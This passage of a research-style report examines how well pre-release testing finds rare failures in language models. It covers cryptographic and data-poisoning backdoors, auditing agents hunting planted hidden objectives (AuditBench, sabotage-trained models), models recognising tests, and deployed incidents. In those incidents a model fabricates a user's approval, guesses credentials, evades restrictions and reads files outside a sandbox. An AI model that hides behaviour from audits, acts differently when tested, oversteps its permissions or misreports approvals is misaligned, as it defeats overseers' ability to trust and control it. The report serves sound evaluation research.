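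Distinguishing the secret distribution from the normal one is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a version for another simple network. This version relies on the hardness of the *planted clique* problem. In a large group where each pair of people are friends with probability 1/2, the task is to detect whether someone has secretly picked a small subgroup and made all its members friends with each other.

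Unlike with the signature version, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can get the key to this second kind of backdoor by subtracting one from the other. The networks are also far simpler than language models, with a single hidden layer whose weights stay random while only the final weights are trained. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. They show that the signature version can survive it, because the company can rebuild any network at a similar size so that ordinary training steps leave its weights unchanged.

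### Do the cryptographic assumptions still hold?

These proofs rely on conjectures, and AI refuted a well-known conjecture in the same field in October 2026, so it's worth checking each one.

The signature construction requires *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. They can exist only if P ≠ NP, that is, if some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 3, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that this question is still open. He believes that P ≠ NP because an efficient algorithm for finding a needle in a mostly unstructured haystack seems impossible to him, but he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

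The conjecture refuted in October was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). That is fewer than 2^(cn) for large n but still grows faster than any fixed power of n. The algorithm is therefore not efficient in the sense used in the backdoor proofs, so one-way functions may still exist.

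On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They haven't published their methods, but they say the weaknesses don't affect the US government's new standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The backdoor works with essentially any secure signature scheme, so a dishonest company could switch to an unaffected one.

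The lattice assumption also withstood a recent attack on closely related problems. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some problems on *structured* lattices, whose extra regularity makes cryptography faster. The backdoor relies on arbitrary lattices, which lack this structure. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such findings, explains in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic reported no better attacks on unstructured lattices, and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for their security.

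In September, *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reported that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for planted clique when the hidden subgroup is much smaller than the square root of the total number of people. In November, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) based an encryption scheme on a version of the conjecture that no such algorithm exists, so researchers still consider the conjecture credible.

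All of these assumptions therefore stand in early December 2026. None has a proof, however, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis had stood since 1999.

### Would ordinary training produce such a failure?

An attacker can hide a failure this well, but that doesn't mean ordinary training will do so by accident. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish their backdoors, which only someone with the key can use, from the small input changes that fool normally trained classifiers and that anyone may discover.

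A more recent result suggests that training from examples can't create a cryptographic lock. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels in its training data. Suppose training on m labeled examples produces a model that reacts to a secret trigger. Anyone else with m such examples could run the same training procedure and use the resulting model to recognize the trigger, so the trigger can't be too hard to learn from examples.

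Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the attempt to reconstruct the trigger improved together as the number of examples grew. When the secret made the trigger cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance. Ordinary training also works from examples, so it probably wouldn't produce anything like a signature checker.

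But a failure can be easy to learn from examples and almost impossible to find without them. A model could easily learn to react to a fixed five-word phrase, but a tester who has never seen the phrase would have 10²⁰ combinations to search. Kaneko acknowledges that the proof concerns reconstructing a trigger from labeled examples, which is a different problem from finding the first failure.

Ordinary training seldom leads a model to attach a special reply to one arbitrary phrase. It adjusts weights that affect many queries at once, so bad behavior learned from one kind of query will often show up in similar ones. The rising scores in AdaTest are consistent with this.

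Some natural failures begin abruptly, though, as GPT-5.2's multiplication errors did. A tester who checked only smaller products would have had no warning, but could still have found the errors with a good guess, because trying larger numbers is an obvious next step.

### How many planted behaviors do auditing agents find?

Like the weaknesses planted to test EvalTree, planted behaviors let researchers measure *recall*, which here means the share of existing failures that a search finds.

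For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four human teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model. Three teams found it. Later, in July 2025, Anthropic gave the same task to an *investigator agent*, a language model that can chat with the target, search its training data and inspect its internal activity.

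A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It often failed because it fixed on an early guess and stopped considering others. When many agents worked in parallel and another agent combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent agents with a 13% chance each would produce at least one correct answer 43% of the time, so either the parallel agents tended to make the same mistakes or the combining step discarded some correct answers. The researchers had used this task while developing the agent, so its success rate on an unfamiliar task could be lower.

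A second agent had an easier job. It received a description of a behavior and had to build a test to distinguish models with the behavior from models without it. It succeeded in 88% of runs, and its failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviors. So even with a description, a tester may struggle to write queries that elicit a rare behavior.

A third agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for any worrying behavior, without being given a description of what to find. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but also produced many suspicious conversations that a person had to review. Ten behaviors are too few to estimate recall precisely. Even if they were a random sample of all such behaviors, the true value could be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

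A search can also find a failure and then lose it in the summary. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated agent tested these and two harmless versions in about 2,100 conversations each. A researcher then used the results to correctly identify all five models within two hours.

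The agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs in its report. It had almost always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but this evidence was lost when it averaged the scores and summarized thousands of conversations. The harmless versions also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the averages harder to tell apart. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores, which can be more informative than any average when a failure is rare.

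The saboteurs made no effort to hide, so the test doesn't show whether the audit would catch one that did. Treutlein and colleagues also point out that a model might recognize an audit and behave well until the audit ends.

### What AuditBench measured

*AuditBench*, released in early 2026, is the largest of these tests. It contains 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

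The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. They trained one group of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and another group on 40,000 invented documents that described a model behaving this way. Many of the models revealed the behavior when asked about it, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers then trained them not to disclose it.

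*AuditBench* used two methods to train models not to confess to the behavior. One was to train on examples of replies that didn't reveal it. The other was Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which uses both good and bad examples and so also teaches the model what to avoid. Before this step, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. After KTO, *AuditBench* reports rates of about 2% and 1%.

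Claude Haiku 4.5 was the investigator. It submitted up to ten guesses about the planted behavior, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers compared 13 sets of tools, with 16 runs per model for each set. The table shows some of the results.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering the target's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |
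| Chat, plus reports from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus batches of replies whose opening words the tool chooses | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus batches of user messages written by the target | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus batches of plain text continued by the target | 58.0% |

In the three best tools, a second model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all at once. When the investigator had to use the same techniques one prompt at a time, its success rate was no better than with chat alone. The investigator never tried plain text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Much of the improvement therefore came from sending more varied queries instead of relying on the investigator to think of them.

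Some tools distracted the investigator. It identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 with Petri's reports, because it relied on the reports and explored less by itself. The reports did help it find another behavior, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 runs instead of 17. Steering the target toward honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads.

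Even clear evidence didn't always lead the investigator to the right answer. One planted behavior made the model more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's reports described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

### How the method of planting changes the result

The training method affected success about as much as the tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and then received the simpler training against confessing. On models that had learned from conversations and then received KTO, it succeeded in 22.2%. Both groups had the same 14 behaviors. On the harder group, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above chat alone, and most lowered it.

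Plain text continuation worked especially well on the models trained on documents, with success rates above 80%, probably because the target is writing the kind of text from which it first learned the behavior. A tester can't expect the same advantage with a failure that the model didn't learn from documents.

One case shows how a tester can avoid the query lower bound. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely found this in ordinary conversations because nothing in the replies pointed to Anthropic. But when a tool asked the target to write the *user's* next message, the user in some of these messages claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed this lead and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

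In normal replies, this trigger was as hidden as the medicine in the opening example. The target revealed it in a different kind of output because it had learned about such users in training. A similar approach might reveal a natural failure if the relevant queries were common in the training data. A model that fails because it was trained on too few queries of some kind is less likely to write one unprompted.

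### From planted behaviors to natural failures

If an agent often misses a planted flaw that the people who planted it can trigger reliably, it will probably also miss natural failures that are equally subtle. Finding a planted flaw is weaker evidence that the agent would find natural ones, because planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. *AuditBench* acknowledges that training a model on one narrow behavior changes a small, readable part of its internal activity, whereas a natural problem may be more spread out.

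AuditBench's models had learned not to reveal their behavior, but a model that makes arithmetic mistakes usually doesn't hide them. A test with planted failures may therefore underestimate how easily a search finds ordinary errors. It may also overestimate how easily a search finds the rare failures that developers worry about most.

For the same reason, a developer can't use recall on planted failures to calculate how many natural failures remain. Suppose a search finds 12 natural failures. We would expect about 23 in total if its recall is 51.3%, as on AuditBench's easiest group, but about 54 if it is 22.2%, as on the hardest. The benchmark doesn't show which estimate is closer for a real model, and both would be too low if the model also had kinds of failure that the search never finds.

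Repeating the test doesn't solve this problem. AuditBench has nearly 900 runs for each set of tools, so its success rates are precise for its 56 models. But the models share only 14 behaviors, all chosen by researchers who could describe them in a sentence and write scenarios that triggered them. The list therefore can't include natural failures that nobody has thought of.

Researchers could learn more about rare failures by planting the same flaw at several levels of rarity. One model might give bad advice about all medicines, another about a single class of drugs, and a third about one drug. Without hints or good guesses, a search with 10,000 queries can find at most 1% of flaws that each affect one query in a million. The results would show how rare a flaw must be before recall starts to fall, and whether hints or good guesses keep recall above this theoretical limit.

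## What has search before release found and missed in deployed models?

Developers learn what a search of a real model missed only later, from users, outside testers or their own monitoring, whereas researchers who plant a flaw know in advance what a search should find. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published detailed records of what their tests found and missed, based on different methods. Anthropic's broadest test puts a new model in invented scenarios. OpenAI has rerun old ChatGPT conversations with new models and compared the predicted rates of misbehavior with the rates after release.

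### Auditing with invented scenarios

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an audit with about 4,100 sessions. The two are versions of one model with different safeguards. The sessions start from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. In each session, an investigator model tries to get the target model to behave in concerning ways. The investigator can write the system prompt, play the user, make up tool results, or go back and try a different message, so one session can contain dozens of conversations. A judge model then scores the target on several dozen behaviors, such as deceiving the user. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes an earlier audit, of Claude Mythos Preview, which had 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 descriptions.

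The search is adaptive within a session because the investigator chooses each message based on the replies so far. But people write most of the scenarios in advance, so the audit mainly covers areas where they expect problems.

The judge scores every session on nearly every behavior, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. A behavior's average score therefore depends on how many scenarios could lead to it and isn't a failure rate. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. By this measure, Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5. It was more prone to accept claims of permission that it couldn't verify, and slightly more prone to get around a required approval.

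Anthropic monitored its own staff's real work with the model and found similar behavior in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs. In one case, the model needed the user's approval to delete something and made up a quotation from the user. A random sample of 4,100 outputs would have had at most a one-in-three chance of containing such behavior. The audit found the tendency because it included scenarios where approval mattered.

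Outside researchers can run similar audits with Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool. The user supplies *seed instructions*, short descriptions of scenarios. An auditor model acts them out with the target, and a judge scores the conversations. Bloom, a related tool, starts from a description of one behavior and writes many scenarios to measure it. Petri is better suited to a broad search, and Bloom to a behavior already identified. With both, the results depend on the scenarios, and different audits can disagree. The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that, by Anthropic's own measure, this model mentioned more often than recent models did that it might be in a test, while Petri showed the opposite.

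The judge in the Fable 5.1 audit was Claude Mythos 5, which was also one of the two investigators. Models from one family may overlook the same problems. Anthropic tests whether Claude favors other Claude models by having it grade bad behavior and sometimes telling it that another Claude was responsible. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient when told this, by 0.1 points out of 10. It was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, so Mythos 5 apparently showed none. This test doesn't measure whether the judge misses the same problems as the target. Anthropic's description of the audit gives no figure for how often the judge agrees with people.

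Anthropic lists several blind spots, including very long tasks, groups of models working together, languages other than English, and tasks that can't be completed without breaking a rule. It also had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the report with internal discussions. The model's feedback was that the list omitted the limited coverage of some rare but serious behaviors. Anthropic replied that some behaviors are too rare to characterize well in any feasible number of sessions, and called this an inherent limitation of behavioral tests.

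### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an older model in use can take more realistic queries from that model's logs. Williams and colleagues did this in the study mentioned earlier, in which new models continued real ChatGPT conversations. They used a judge model to count 20 known types of misbehavior and an automated audit to look for new types. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, excluding business accounts, API traffic, and conversations with attached files.

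Williams and colleagues compared this method with a standard OpenAI test that uses "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some type of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction in 12 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in seven. For example, extremist content became about five times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, though it was still rare. The challenging prompts missed this increase because they produced no extremist content from either model.

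Anthropic has used a similar method for a narrower purpose. Its report on Mythos Preview includes a test for destructive actions based on resampled coding sessions. OpenAI also uses real conversations to look for unknown problems. Its judge models find conversations in which the user's mood worsens, assess whether ChatGPT caused this, and cluster the results.

### How close were the predictions?

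The table compares predicted and observed rates per 100,000 replies for seven of the 20 types of misbehavior. The first column of figures gives the previous model's rates.

| Type of misbehavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
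| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Pretending that a calculation was a web search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

One of the best predictions was within 5% of the actual rate of false statements about tools, which had tripled. But five of the 20 predictions were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which made the model look safer than it was.

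Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their method would predict better than simply assuming nothing would change, but the results didn't support it. The method's prediction was closer for 11 of the 20 types and no better on average. It did better on the 11 types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer for eight. Developers most need a warning about these types, but nobody knows beforehand which ones they will be.

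The team registered its first predictions on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, but replaced them on April 20 after making the simulation more realistic. The model was in use by then, though nobody on the team had looked at the results.

 

The comparison also depends on the judge, which scored both the simulated and the real replies. If it wrongly flags three good replies in 100,000, more than half of the recorded cases would be false for a type of misbehavior with an observed rate of about five in 100,000. The simulation would predict these false flags just as well as real failures. Close agreement therefore shows that the simulation can predict the judge's flags, but not necessarily real failures.

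Sample size limits which new types of misbehavior an audit can find. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4. A type that appears 20 times on average has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new, so if the assumption holds, any new type was probably rarer than one in 35,000 replies. The evidence for the assumption is one fairly common behavior that the audit detected in hindsight. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing at all in a simulation of a million.

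Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When this model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services, another model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked these aids, the rate was 11.6%.

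Outsiders can try the method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI calculates that a failure must occur in about 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000.

### Do models recognize tests?

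A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a finished conversation was a test. They also had monitors check the tested model's reasoning for signs that it suspected an alignment test and, separately, for signs that it was thinking about how someone would grade or oversee it.

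| Source of conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The first measure shows how easy the tests are to identify, often from their format, such as an exam-style question, but it doesn't show that the model noticed it was being tested while working. The 26.8% comes almost entirely from one test in which the model could sabotage a safety evaluation, and the figure was 4% or less on most of the other scheming tests. The replayed conversations were GPT-5.2's own, so the comparison doesn't show whether a new model would notice that an older one had written the earlier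 replies.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. Some kinds of misbehavior increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions.

Models may also recognize a test without saying so. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into text to examine an early version of Mythos 5.1 as it talked with a simulated user who had become dependent on it. The model behaved well, but the translations described the conversation as a graded exercise. In other cases, the translations suggested that the model was treating the environment as fake, and it still took an unauthorized action.

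A model could hide a behavior, even without recognizing tests, by acting on it very rarely. An action taken on average once in 100,000 conversations would have about a 4% chance of appearing in 4,100 conversations, but would occur about ten times in a million conversations.

### Failures that testing missed

While Mythos 5.1 was in training, people reading its transcripts noticed that some computer tasks opened with a login screen but provided no password, and that training rewarded the model for guessing one. Anthropic then built a test for this situation, and all its production models tried to guess the credentials in every run. Mythos 5.1 also made more serious attempts to get around the restrictions in about 20% of runs. Anthropic had checked the training tasks for such loopholes, but it had used older models that were too weak to find some of them, and it hadn't rechecked old tasks after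 improving its methods.

Search failed for the earlier models, apparently because no test covered the situation. It found the habit in Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic removed the faulty tasks only from later training runs, so the model still had the habit at release.

The false web searches in the table above began with GPT-5.1, when OpenAI wasn't yet tracking this behavior. Williams and colleagues found that their audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release, so the failure was common enough to show up in a sample. By GPT-5.4, the judge was set up to detect it, but the predicted rate was still far too low. They attribute this mainly to differences between the simulation and the live system. They suspect the most important difference was in the software that generated the replies, which they have since fixed.

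In the third case, an outside partner ran Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems, but let it send code to a compiler outside. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported a low level of misaligned behavior in its automated assessment.

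Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity because the model didn't hide what it did or change anything outside the test. Testing missed the behavior because it was rare and required an unusual flaw in the sandbox, and because no one noticed the earlier case in existing records. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, rather than its own tests, caught both this case and more serious incidents in cybersecurity tests. It has since added a measure of sandbox escape attempts. The November report on the next model has separate sections on impossible tasks and sandbox escapes, according to the contents listed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

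### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic doesn't include its list of scenarios in the report or state how many could lead to each behavior, so readers can't tell whether a low score reflects good behavior or a lack of relevant scenarios. It gives the monitoring results as upper limits, such as "less than 0.01%", without saying how many outputs they are based on. Anthropic also mentions two observations by outside partners that it can't describe without their permission, though it considers them less concerning than the sandbox case.

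OpenAI's study reports predicted and observed rates for every type of misbehavior, so readers can see how far off its predictions were, but it omits the judge's error rates, which readers would need to convert those figures into rates of real failures. Its comparisons with real use after release cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic, so they don't show how well the method predicts failures in business accounts or in other companies' products built on the same models.
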